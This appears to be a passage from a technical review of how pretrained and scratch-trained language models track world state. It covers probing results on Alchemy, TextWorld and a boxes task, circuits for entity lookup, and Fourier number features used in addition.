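| Fine-tuned only (from scratch) | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Guess: no change from the start | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
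| Guess: most common final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

On Alchemy, fine-tuning added 10.0 points to the pretrained T5's whole-state score but only 1.1 to the randomly initialized network's. On TextWorld, it added 14.9 points to the pretrained network's score and 3.1 to the other's. The game data was evidently much more useful to a network that had already learned English. Li, Nye and Andreas conclude that the readable state comes mainly from pretraining, since removing pretraining lowers T5's score more than removing fine-tuning does.

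The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two rows without pretraining show the better result from a BART-sized and a T5-sized network, which came from the BART-sized one. BART's results also support the conclusion less consistently. On TextWorld, it reached 48.7% with both stages and 23.2% with pretraining alone. On Alchemy, neither stage achieved much without the other. BART reached 7.6% with both and 1.1% with pretraining alone, while training from scratch gave 1.5%. The last two results differ by only around four of the roughly one thousand Alchemy states in the test sequences.

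The scores for single beakers are much closer together because most beakers are easy to guess. An instruction affects at most two of the seven, so guessing that a beaker still has its starting contents is right 62.7% of the time. The network trained from scratch scores almost exactly the same. Guessing this for every beaker never gets the whole state right, because at least one has changed. Errors also compound in whole-state scores. If readings of the seven beakers were independent, 75.5% accuracy on each would get about 14% of whole states right (0.755⁷), and 62.8% would get about 4%.

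The probe may exaggerate the benefit of pretraining because the network under test also produces the vectors for the possible answers. A network without pretraining may therefore have worse answer vectors as well as a worse encoding of the beakers. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced BART's answer vectors with ones built from hand-made features, its single-beaker score fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. The answer vectors clearly affect the score, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between the rows they explain.

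### Making two beakers look empty

To test whether the networks use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas edited the activations of fine-tuned BART and T5 models. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first encoding with the corresponding vectors from the second encoding. No input text had produced this combination, but if the vectors encode the beakers' current contents, the combined encoding should represent a world in which both beakers are empty.

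The decoder then wrote the next instruction from the edited vectors. For T5, 75.4% of the instructions made sense with both beakers empty, meaning they did not try to pour, drain or mix either one. Without the edit, the figure was 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second. For BART, the figure was 57.7% with the edit, and 20.4% and 16.1% respectively without it.

So the decoder uses what the encoder stores in a beaker's description. But Kim and Schuster point out that the transplanted vectors always came from a text in which someone had drained that beaker. The word "drain" could mark the description as empty without the network computing any amounts or colours. A harder test would transplant the vectors for a beaker that had received liquid from another, and check whether later instructions fit its new contents. The published edits also involve only pretrained networks, so they don't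 show the effect of the starting weights.

### What the probe gets right

Kim and Schuster also separated the trivial Alchemy cases from the non-trivial ones. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker still had its initial contents. In another 24.9%, it had started with liquid and was now empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. Together these trivial cases make up 87.6% of the total. The probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest. In the three-beaker example, only the first beaker, with its four units of brown, is a non-trivial case.

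The error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas fits this well. Their BART probe was right for 55.4% of the beakers that had changed, but two thirds of those beakers were empty. If the 3.1% also holds for BART, the probe must have been right for about 81% of the empty beakers and almost none of the others. When it was wrong, it predicted the initial contents 36.8% of the time and "empty" the other 63.2%, so it never wrongly predicted a new mixture.

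Kim and Schuster did not repeat the split for networks without pretraining, but the hard cases are only 12.4% of the total, so getting 3.1% of them right adds just 0.4 points to the single-beaker score. The fine-tuned T5 leads the scratch network by 12.7 points, so nearly all of that lead must come from beakers that had not changed or had become empty.

Getting the easy cases right is still a real benefit of pretraining, because a network has to connect "the last red beaker" with the right description and know that throwing out the rest leaves nothing. But the evidence does not support the claim that pretraining gave these networks a representation of beaker contents that they update through a series of pours and mixes. Whole-state scores don't support it either, because a state with one drained beaker and six untouched ones contains no hard cases.

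The imbalance also appears outside Alchemy. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that every model tested on a later text-game benchmark did much better when an action left the state unchanged. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 34.7 points in those cases and by 8.9 points when the state changed.

But the 3.1% may understate what the networks encode. Li, Nye and Andreas trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's activations, and it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The decoder got none right from a random encoder. Perhaps the activations contain the state in a nonlinear form, as Othello-GPT's seemed to before researchers changed the labels. But a decoder is powerful enough to do some of the tracking itself, so this result doesn't show how much of the state the activations already contain.

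The evidence of tracking is better for other pretrained models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models on short, naturally worded stories in which people move objects around. Without fine-tuning on the task, a 410-million-parameter model identified where an object ended up about as well as people did. The test compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong location, which is easier than reading out the exact contents of seven beakers.

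### Does TextWorld have the same problem?

To some extent it does. Many facts, such as which room the chest of drawers is in, are the same in every game, and a probe can learn these from its own training data. Even on propositions that vary, Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer was right 88.5% of the time, which makes T5's 96.9% much less impressive. In the table above, guessing the most common state does slightly better on single entities than the network trained from scratch.

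Where the probe could find the information in TextWorld is also suspicious. In Alchemy, the probe was almost useless unless it used the right beaker's description. In TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas could read an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object almost as well as from mentions of the object itself (93.2% versus 94.6% for T5). The network may spread information about the state across the text, or the probe may often answer from the proposition alone.

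But every probe could learn the common answers, so they can't explain the differences between the four conditions. The clearest evidence comes from BART's results for properties such as open, locked or eaten. The probe got every property in a state right 94.5% of the time with both stages of training, 75.4% with pretraining alone, 44.0% from scratch and 35.4% with random weights. Guessing the most common answers scored 33.4%. Pretraining made a large difference here, though nobody has separated the hard property changes from the easy ones, such as when the reply "You close the chest" states the new property.

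The evidence is weaker for relations, such as which object is in which container or which room is east of another. Pretraining alone gave 32.7%, barely above the 30.1% from assuming that nothing had changed, and training from scratch gave 26.8%. The most common errors were about compass directions between rooms, which are the same in every game. A low whole-state score on TextWorld can therefore reflect poor knowledge of a fixed map as much as a failure to track changes.

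Fine-tuning on transcripts also teaches a network the game's phrasing. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often recent models could predict TextWorld's next response exactly. GPT-5 did so 9.2% of the time without examples and 44.3% with three in the prompt, while fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached about 70%. Three examples are too few to teach GPT-5 much about the game world, so its improvement probably came largely from seeing the format. Some of the gain from fine-tuning in the four-way comparison could likewise come from familiarity with the format.

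Fine-tuning on transcripts did not teach BART everything about the state either. According to *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022), additional training on 500 explicit state descriptions reduced BART's coherence errors on TextWorld by 4%.

### Why pretraining helped here but not in Othello

The amount of data is an obvious difference. Alchemy and TextWorld have a few thousand sequences each, while the full Othello dataset has more than 20 million games. Under the transfer law, pretraining should matter most when data is scarce.

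Scarce training data can't be the whole explanation, though. When Yuan and Søgaard trained on only 2,000 synthetic Othello games, six of their seven pretrained models, including BART and T5, still made more illegal moves than the versions trained from scratch. BART made 77.2% illegal moves with pretraining and 73.6% without, and T5 made 69.4% and 65.8%. Pretraining helped on Alchemy and, if anything, hurt on Othello, even though the two training sets were similar in size. Alchemy's instructions come to roughly 146,000 words, at about 40 words per sequence, and the Othello games contain 120,000 moves.

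Language is the more likely reason. Othello's 60 symbols are new to every network, but in Alchemy a pretrained network already has useful vectors for "pour", "red" and "last". A network starting from scratch must learn both English and how the beakers behave from the same 146,000 words, and we can't tell from its low score which of the two it failed to learn. The crowd workers' varied wording seems to cause much of the difficulty even for a pretrained network. BART's whole-state score rose from 7.6% to 35.9% when Li, Nye and Andreas used instructions from fixed templates instead.

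A direct test would describe Alchemy's beakers in an arbitrary code and Othello in English sentences, then train both a pretrained model and a randomly initialized one on each. If pretraining helps because the task is described in English, its advantage should shrink on the coded Alchemy and grow on the English Othello.

A recent experiment with the board game Diplomacy suggests that pretraining can help even when the input isn't ordinary English. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the next board from the current one and all seven players' orders. The input uses terse abbreviations such as "A WAL" for an army in Wales. With 20,000 training examples, the pretrained version predicted 59.7% of boards exactly, compared with 32.0% for the version trained from scratch. They chose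 a separate learning rate for the scratch version, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the gap.

They also split the results by difficulty for both starting points, which Kim and Schuster's reanalysis did not do. In the easy phases of the game, where orders rarely interfere with one another, the pretrained model scored 96.4% and the one trained from scratch scored 59.9%. In the hard phases, units support and block each other, so carrying out every order as written gives the right board only 4.8% of the time. The pretrained model scored 23.6% there and the scratch model 4.6%. With 320,000 examples, both models were perfect on the easy phases, but the gap on the hard ones had widened.

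In Diplomacy, pretraining helped with the interactions themselves, which the Alchemy results could not show. Qwen3 may have learned the game's rules and notation from the web, where both are easy to find. The task is also simpler in one respect, because the prompt contains the current board and the model has to work out only one step. Ni and colleagues scored only the predicted boards and did not probe activations.

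## Objects moved between boxes: pretraining, code and circuit reuse

Kim and Schuster found that most Alchemy questions need no real tracking, so they designed a test with fewer easy answers. Its world has seven numbered boxes that hold ordinary objects, such as a bell or a guitar. A short text lists what is in each box, then describes up to 12 operations that put new objects into a box, remove objects, or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains".

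In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass then moves to Box 4, a guitar moves in from Box 2, and a few other operations change other boxes. Box 6 ends up with the guitar and the knife. An answer counts as correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

Kim and Schuster tried to block four shortcuts. A model might use associations from pretraining about where things usually end up, such as eggs in a bowl, so they used objects that could plausibly be in any box. A single word might reveal the answer, as "drain" did in Alchemy, so the basic task has no operation that simply empties a box. A model might match phrases from its training data, so some versions of the test use different wording or different objects. Finally, it might learn templates and fill in the object names, so no pattern of initial object counts (such as 2111111, where the first box holds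 two objects and the others one each) appears in both the training and test data.

Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 random scenarios and asked about all seven boxes at the start and after each of the 12 operations, which makes 91 questions per scenario. Many of these questions are easy because each operation affects at most two boxes. They therefore report accuracy separately by how many operations had affected the box.

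### T5 with and without pretraining

T5-base, one of the models from the Alchemy experiments, was trained on 990 scenarios, starting from either its pretrained weights or random ones. The pretrained version was nearly perfect on new scenarios. The version without pretraining did much worse and almost always answered that the box was empty.

Kim and Schuster conclude that pretraining is crucial for learning the task. That is clearly true with this much training, but the randomly initialized network's mistakes suggest that it never began to track objects at all. A box can hold up to three of 100 objects, which allows 166,750 different non-empty combinations, so "empty" is probably the most common single answer and the best constant guess for a network that ignores its input. Even describing an untouched box requires copying a name from the text, which this T5 had apparently not learned to do.

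The T5 trained from scratch went through its 90,090 training questions only once, and Kim and Schuster report only one learning rate. They mention that extra passes did little for fine-tuning, but experiments by Rothermel and colleagues suggest that a network starting from random weights may need many more passes and a different learning rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a T5 trained from scratch for long enough would learn to track the boxes.

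Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned the pretrained T5 on harder versions of the task. The baseline in the table is a random guess of up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box.

| Version | What makes it harder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | The test objects never appear in training | Slightly worse |
| More operations | At most 2 operations in training, up to 12 in the test | Over 45% correct even on long sequences |
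| New wording | "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" in one dataset, "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C" in the other | Much worse, but above the baseline |
| New wording and more operations | Both changes at once | No better than the baseline |
| Unnamed contents | Some operations read "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" | Slightly worse |
| Ambiguous names | "The guitar" may be the red or the blue one, depending on the box | Slightly worse |

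The steep drop with new wording suggests that part of what T5 learned in fine-tuning was how to process particular sentence patterns. T5's pretraining should have taught it what "pick up" and "place" mean, so if fine-tuning had taught it a general way to keep track of containers, a paraphrase should have mattered less.

When operations left contents unnamed and used ambiguous names, nearly all the mistakes were on questions that depended on those operations. To follow "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", a model must first work out what Box 2 holds at that moment.

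### Does code teach models to track?

Kim and Schuster also tested several models without fine-tuning, using two worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. GPT-3.5 beat the random baseline and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations had affected a box.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on code as well as text and had also tuned it with human feedback. To separate the two effects, Kim and Schuster compared six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The three trained on code did better than the three trained mainly on text, even though code-davinci-002, one of the code models, had no human-feedback tuning. They suggest that code gives a stronger training signal for tracking than prose does, because predicting a program correctly requires knowing the current values of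 its variables.

OpenAI disclosed little about these models, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea on open ones, comparing base models with versions trained further on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek's model at 7 billion. It helped Llama 2 at 7 billion and Google's Gemma at 8 billion only a little. Neither version of the 7-billion Llama 2 beat the random baseline when one or more operations had affected the box. The amount of code may matter as well as model size, since DeepSeek's coding model had 2 trillion tokens of additional training and Code Llama had 500 billion.

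Training on mathematics helped much less. On boxes that at least one operation had affected, Code Llama 34B scored 45.5%, and Llemma 34B, the same model with further training on mathematics, scored 47.9%. Fine-tuning the original Llama 7B on arithmetic raised its score from 4.3% to 5.9%, but lowered its accuracy on untouched boxes from 97.9% to 89.3%. Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant, helped base models, especially small ones, but had mixed effects on code models. Code Llama 70B-Instruct, which had both code training and alignment tuning, scored highest, at 64.9%.

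Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so it would be unfair to conclude that mathematics is less useful than code. Some of the gain from code could also come from longer training. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and there was no control model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text.

Drożdż and Heilbron object that the boxes task is more like executing a program than understanding a story, so it may exaggerate how much code training a model needs. On their stories, accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion), without any specialised code training. But naming one object's location is easier than listing a box's contents, because the last sentence about the object often gives the answer. Pythia was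 also trained on some code, since its training corpus, the Pile, includes code from GitHub. The results on the stories are good evidence that simple tracking doesn't need a huge or code-specialised model, but they don't show that code is irrelevant to the boxes task.

Drożdż and Heilbron also found that instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 points when the models had to write an answer, but did not raise it when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to a right and a wrong answer. Some of the benefit of alignment tuning on the boxes task may likewise come from models getting better at writing answers rather than at tracking objects.

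### A circuit for looking up a box

Accuracy scores can't show whether further training gives a model a new method or improves an old one. To find out, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the circuit that retrieves a box's contents. They treated a circuit as a set of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information between token positions.

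The simplified task leaves out all the operations. The text gives the locations of seven objects ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on), and the model completes "Box F contains the". The model has to look up the box's contents but does not have to update them.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they used path patching. They ran the model on a normal text and on a second text with different objects, labels and question, then inserted activations from the second run into one path between components in the first. A large drop in the probability of the right answer means that the path matters. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads, with 72 heads in total after pruning. In the example, the groups work as follows:

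1. At the first "F", where the text says what is in the box, Structure Reader heads collect information from that part of the text.
2. At the second "F", in the question, Position Detector heads look back to the first "F" and pick up the position of the object that belongs with it.
3. At the last token, "the", Position Transmitter heads receive this position.
4. Also at the last token, Value Fetcher heads use the position to find the word "apple", and make it the most probable next word.

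So the early steps pass along something like "the first object", not the word "apple" or the label F. Prakash and colleagues tested this by inserting activations from a text that asked about its third box into one that asked about its first. The model then tended to name the third object in the text it was completing, rather than the object in the other text's third box.

They next checked Vicuna, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic. To test the original 72 heads alone, they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

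| Model | Fine-tuning | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Randomly chosen sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%. In Goat and FLoat, the original circuit alone outperforms the entire original Llama, so fine-tuning must have improved it, but it scores 9 or 10 points below the whole fine-tuned model. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original circuit. The original heads still perform the same functions, but about a hundred others now contribute.

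Prakash and colleagues also inserted activations from Goat and FLoat into the original Llama while both models processed the same text. Replacing the outputs of the Value Fetcher heads was enough to raise Llama's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. This worked without a fitted map between the networks, such as a Procrustes alignment, so fine-tuning had left the activations in a form the original network could use directly. This is much stronger evidence that the networks represent information in the same way than similar probe scores would be.

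This evidence compares a pretrained model with its fine-tuned versions, not with a network trained from scratch. The fine-tuning data didn't contain boxes, so it didn't teach a new way of looking up their contents. Better lookup also does not bring better updating, since FLoat's 16-point advantage over Llama shrank to 1.5 points when Kim and colleagues tested both models on boxes whose contents had been changed by operations.

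### Old skills beneath a thin change

It is hard to know which skills a web-trained model had before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by controlling both stages of training. In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count letters in strings from a formal grammar. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a. They then fine-tuned the network to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, they made every string contain exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by a shortcut, counting the a's as before and adding one.

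The fine-tuned network appears to have learned to compute g(f(x)), where f is the old skill (counting the a's) and g is the new step (adding one). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the network count a's again and worsened its performance on the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network.

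They then retrained fine-tuned networks on the old task to see how quickly the skill returned. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had also included plenty of practice at counting b's, and about 3,000 steps if it had included very little. A network that had not learned to count a's in pretraining took 4,500 steps. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is fairly modest, so in that case deleting neurons gave better evidence that the old skill had survived.

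Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that they trained to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned to stop including the twists. Two of the fine-tuned models each put a twist in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the rates were 56% and 44% for the fine-tuned models and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 81% for the fine-tuned models and 44% for the control.

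However, fine-tuning sometimes changes the old computation. In a network that Jain and colleagues had built to count a's, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed which letters the attention heads focused on. Even this higher rate was only a tenth of the average pretraining rate. Training a web model on millions of games is a much larger intervention, and might replace computations that a short round of fine-tuning would only add a wrapper to.

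The counting experiment also shows that a fine-tuned model can do well on its new task without learning it. The network with little earlier training in counting b did poorly on strings where b did not exceed a by one. A model fine-tuned on a synthetic world could have a similar weakness that tests resembling its training data would not reveal.

### Gathering facts at the last token

Prakash and colleagues removed the operations from the boxes task. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restored them in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* and studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without fine-tuning.

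A model could solve the task by keeping an inventory of all seven boxes and updating it after each sentence. Its activations at the end of the text should then encode where every object is, regardless of which box the question is about. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). But probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the model encodes the objects without sorting them by box.

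Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token, once the question has identified the box. If the model instead worked through the operations on that box layer by layer after the question, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they found no such order. They also could not read the box's changing contents from the sentences that describe the operations.

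Low probe scores alone would not rule out an inventory, because linear probes can miss information stored in an unexpected form, as the first ones did on Othello-GPT. How the models add and remove objects is more convincing evidence.

Adding an object works much like the lookup in Llama-7B. The circuit for objects added later shares many of its late heads with the circuit for the starting contents. The early heads are mostly different but seem to do a similar job, linking an object to a box.

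Removing an object is less reliable. After "Remove the hat from Box 0", the activations for the word "hat" carry a removal tag, a signal that makes the model less likely to include the hat in an answer. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the word "hat", the model named the removed object again, but erasing the signal at the box number had no such effect. The effective tag is therefore attached only to the object, and it suppresses the object in answers about any box. Moving an object combines a removal tag with a new link to the destination box.

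Kim and Schuster's design did not block this shortcut, which causes no errors in the original boxes data because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
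| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat text is odd because Box 0 has no hat, and a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. The pill and peach texts are clear, but CodeLlama still failed on more than half of them. Erasing the tag in one layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73% with the pill, but only 24% with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever failed with the peach, so the larger model must take some account of order.

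### How this differs from a board

Othello-GPT's activations encode the whole board after every move, partly because its training task requires it to predict legal moves, which could be almost anywhere on the board. In a text about boxes, hardly any words before the question depend on the full state, and the answer depends on only one box. Being able to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations doesn't prove that the model updates it move by move, since it could recompute the whole position each time, like network B in the lift example. But the full state is present at each step, whereas Tang and colleagues could not find it in CodeLlama.

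A network that updated its state after each move would get the order right automatically, so it could handle a peach being removed and then put back. A model that gathers facts at the end has to work out their order then. This is manageable when every operation specifies the objects it affects. But Othello moves don't specify which discs they flip, so collecting the moves that mention a square is not enough to find its colour.

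"Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" poses the same problem, which may be why the fine-tuned T5 made so many of its mistakes on these operations. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a version of the boxes task with up to 32 operations, all of this type, and argues that such long chains of dependence are harder for standard transformers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't process changes in sequence because the text names the objects. Permutation tasks don't name them, and small networks trained on those tasks learn to combine changes layer by layer.

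A web-trained model therefore probably starts fine-tuning with a good lookup mechanism and a poor updating one. The effect of fine-tuning should depend on the data. The original boxes texts would not push the model to drop the removal tag, because suppressing an object everywhere always gives the right answer in those texts. Judging by the results of Prakash and of Jain and their colleagues, training would more likely strengthen the existing method, and the model could reach nearly perfect accuracy and still omit the second pill. Texts with duplicate and returning objects would penalise the shortcut. On Othello transcripts, the lookup mechanism would not be enough, so the model would have to learn most of the updating from the games. These are predictions, since Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune their models.

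The results also affect how researchers should probe a fine-tuned model. A probe for the whole state at the last token could fail on a model that answers questions about any single box correctly. Researchers would need to ask about each box in turn and probe for its contents before concluding that the model has no world representation.

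## Addition: number features carried over from pretraining

In the box experiments, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that a web-trained model already had, but no network trained from scratch did well enough for a comparison. The comparison is possible with addition, a very small synthetic world in which the state to work out is a single number. Researchers have trained the same network on addition from web-pretrained weights and from scratch, and examined how each version gets its answers.

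### Rough size and remainders

GPT-2's vocabulary has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 520, and the network starts from that token's embedding. The token itself doesn't indicate that 108 comes after 107 or ends in 8, so the embedding has to encode such facts.

One way to encode them is with Fourier features. A Fourier feature places the number n on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

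where T is the period. Adding one moves the point 1/T of the way around, so every T-th number lands on the same spot. With a period of 10, all numbers ending in 8 share a point, and the position gives the last digit. A period of 5 gives the remainder after division by 5, and a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. With a period of 520, the numbers are spread around the circle in order, and the position gives a number's rough size. Long periods correspond to low frequencies and short periods to high ones.

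To add two numbers, a network can add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm, and give each candidate answer a score that is highest where the angles match. For 15 + 93, the circles contribute the following:

- Long periods favour numbers in the region of 108, but hardly distinguish between them. If the score for period 520 is 1 at 108, it is still 0.99993 at 109.
- Period 2: 15 and 93 are both odd, so the sum is even (106, 108, 110).
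- Period 5: the remainders 0 and 3 add to 3 (103, 108, 113).
- Period 10: the last digits 5 and 3 add to 8 (98, 108, 118).

The period-10 score is equally high at 98, 108 and 118, so the rough size only has to be accurate to within about 5 to pick out 108. The short periods rule out the nearest wrong answers. At 109, the period-10 score is down to 0.81 and the period-2 score is −1.

### GPT-2-XL from two starting points

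Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on 27,400 addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, so every sum was a single token. After fine-tuning, the web-pretrained model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly, compared with 94.44% for the same architecture trained from scratch.

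They then converted the output of each layer into scores for all possible answers and broke these scores down into waves of different periods. In the fine-tuned network, periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 had much more power than their neighbours. These peaks are called Fourier spikes. The network trained from scratch had no short-period spikes in its layers or its number embeddings. Its answers were always within 2 of the correct sum and often off by one, as expected from a network that estimates size without computing remainders.

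Zhou and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned network relies on these waves by filtering them out of its attention layers and its MLP layers, which process each token position separately. They classed waves with periods up to about 10.4 as high-frequency and those with longer periods as low-frequency.

| Removed from | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
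| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mostly approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mostly compute its remainders. The errors fit this. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the network was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, its errors were all smaller than 6.

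With only its low frequencies left, the fine-tuned network gets 27.1%, far below the 94.44% of the network trained from scratch, which had no short-period features either. Apparently the scratch network had learned a much finer estimate of size, which the fine-tuned network didn't need. The two networks therefore use different methods, even though their accuracy differs by only five points when the fine-tuned network is intact.

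Their claim that the fine-tuned network approximates a sum first and refines it later is less secure. They inferred this from the middle layers, where the network's provisional answer was often within 10 of the correct sum but rarely exact. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) read sums more precisely from early layers of other models, using a probe designed for wave-shaped representations. The middle layers may therefore encode more than the provisional answers show. The filtering results don't depend on this claim.

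### Transplanting the embeddings

The gap between 99.74% and 94.44% is not enough to identify what the pretrained network carried over. Pretraining also gave it a grasp of the questions' English, working attention heads and weights that may be easier to train. The scratch network trained for ten times as many passes through the data, at ten times the learning rate, and Zhou and colleagues report only one setting for each.

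Their experiment with the smaller GPT-2 (124 million parameters) isolates the effect of the pretrained token embeddings. Trained from scratch, this network reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, kept these frozen, and started every other weight from random values, it reached 100% and learned much faster, with the same result in all five random seeds. The data, number of passes and learning rate were the same in both conditions.

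This is stronger evidence of reuse than the accuracy gap, because the transplanted network had no pretrained layers. The benefit must have come from the embeddings, which the new layers must have learned to use. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding matrix to score possible next tokens, so the transplant probably helped with both reading the numbers and producing the answer. In the Othello comparisons, by contrast, pretrained models had no useful embeddings for the moves because the 60-token vocabulary was new.

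The transplant does not prove that the Fourier features in particular made the difference, since the embeddings also encode the words in the questions and whatever else GPT-2 had learned about numbers. A useful control would keep the pretrained number vectors but shuffle which number each one belongs to. The result shows only that the embeddings are enough for a small network, so the later layers of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL may also have contributed.

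Hand-built embeddings help fill the first gap. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) encoded each number with one sine and cosine pair per digit, using periods such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and trained networks from random weights. On six-digit decimal addition, a network with these features reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples, while networks with ordinary number tokens needed 409,600. With 3,200 examples, it beat a fine-tuned, pretrained Llama 3.2. So Fourier features can help a network learn addition from far fewer examples without any other knowledge from the web, although this method also changed how the network produced its answers, decoding each digit from its own sine and cosine pair.

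### Number features before fine-tuning

Pretrained models already use these features before any fine-tuning on addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. They describe each number with nine quantities, its size plus a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together trace out a generalised helix.

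"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with a nine-term helix approximation of the right number's activations. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to add. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the model seems to use additional structure.

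*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes another kind of reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, when the model is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converts 14 into February. It does not go around a circle of twelve months, even though it represents months in a circle.

However, not all of these models needed the pattern in their embeddings to add accurately. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found it in most of the open models it examined, but hardly at all in OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong. OLMo's later layers may build the features, or it may add in some other way. In a small model that does have the pattern, defects in it increase errors. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted four poorly encoded numbers in a one-billion-parameter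 Llama 3 model to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### Longer numbers and training from scratch

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that transformers can also learn these features without web text, which the comparison of the two GPT-2-XL networks alone would not suggest. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights, only on addition, using two seeds with each of two optimisers, AdamW and Muon.

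When the numbers had up to nine digits, all the runs developed spikes at the expected periods, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings almost perfectly. When the numbers and their sums had at most three digits, the spikes varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained with one seed suddenly learned to add new pairs after a long period of failure, while the model trained with the other seed never did.

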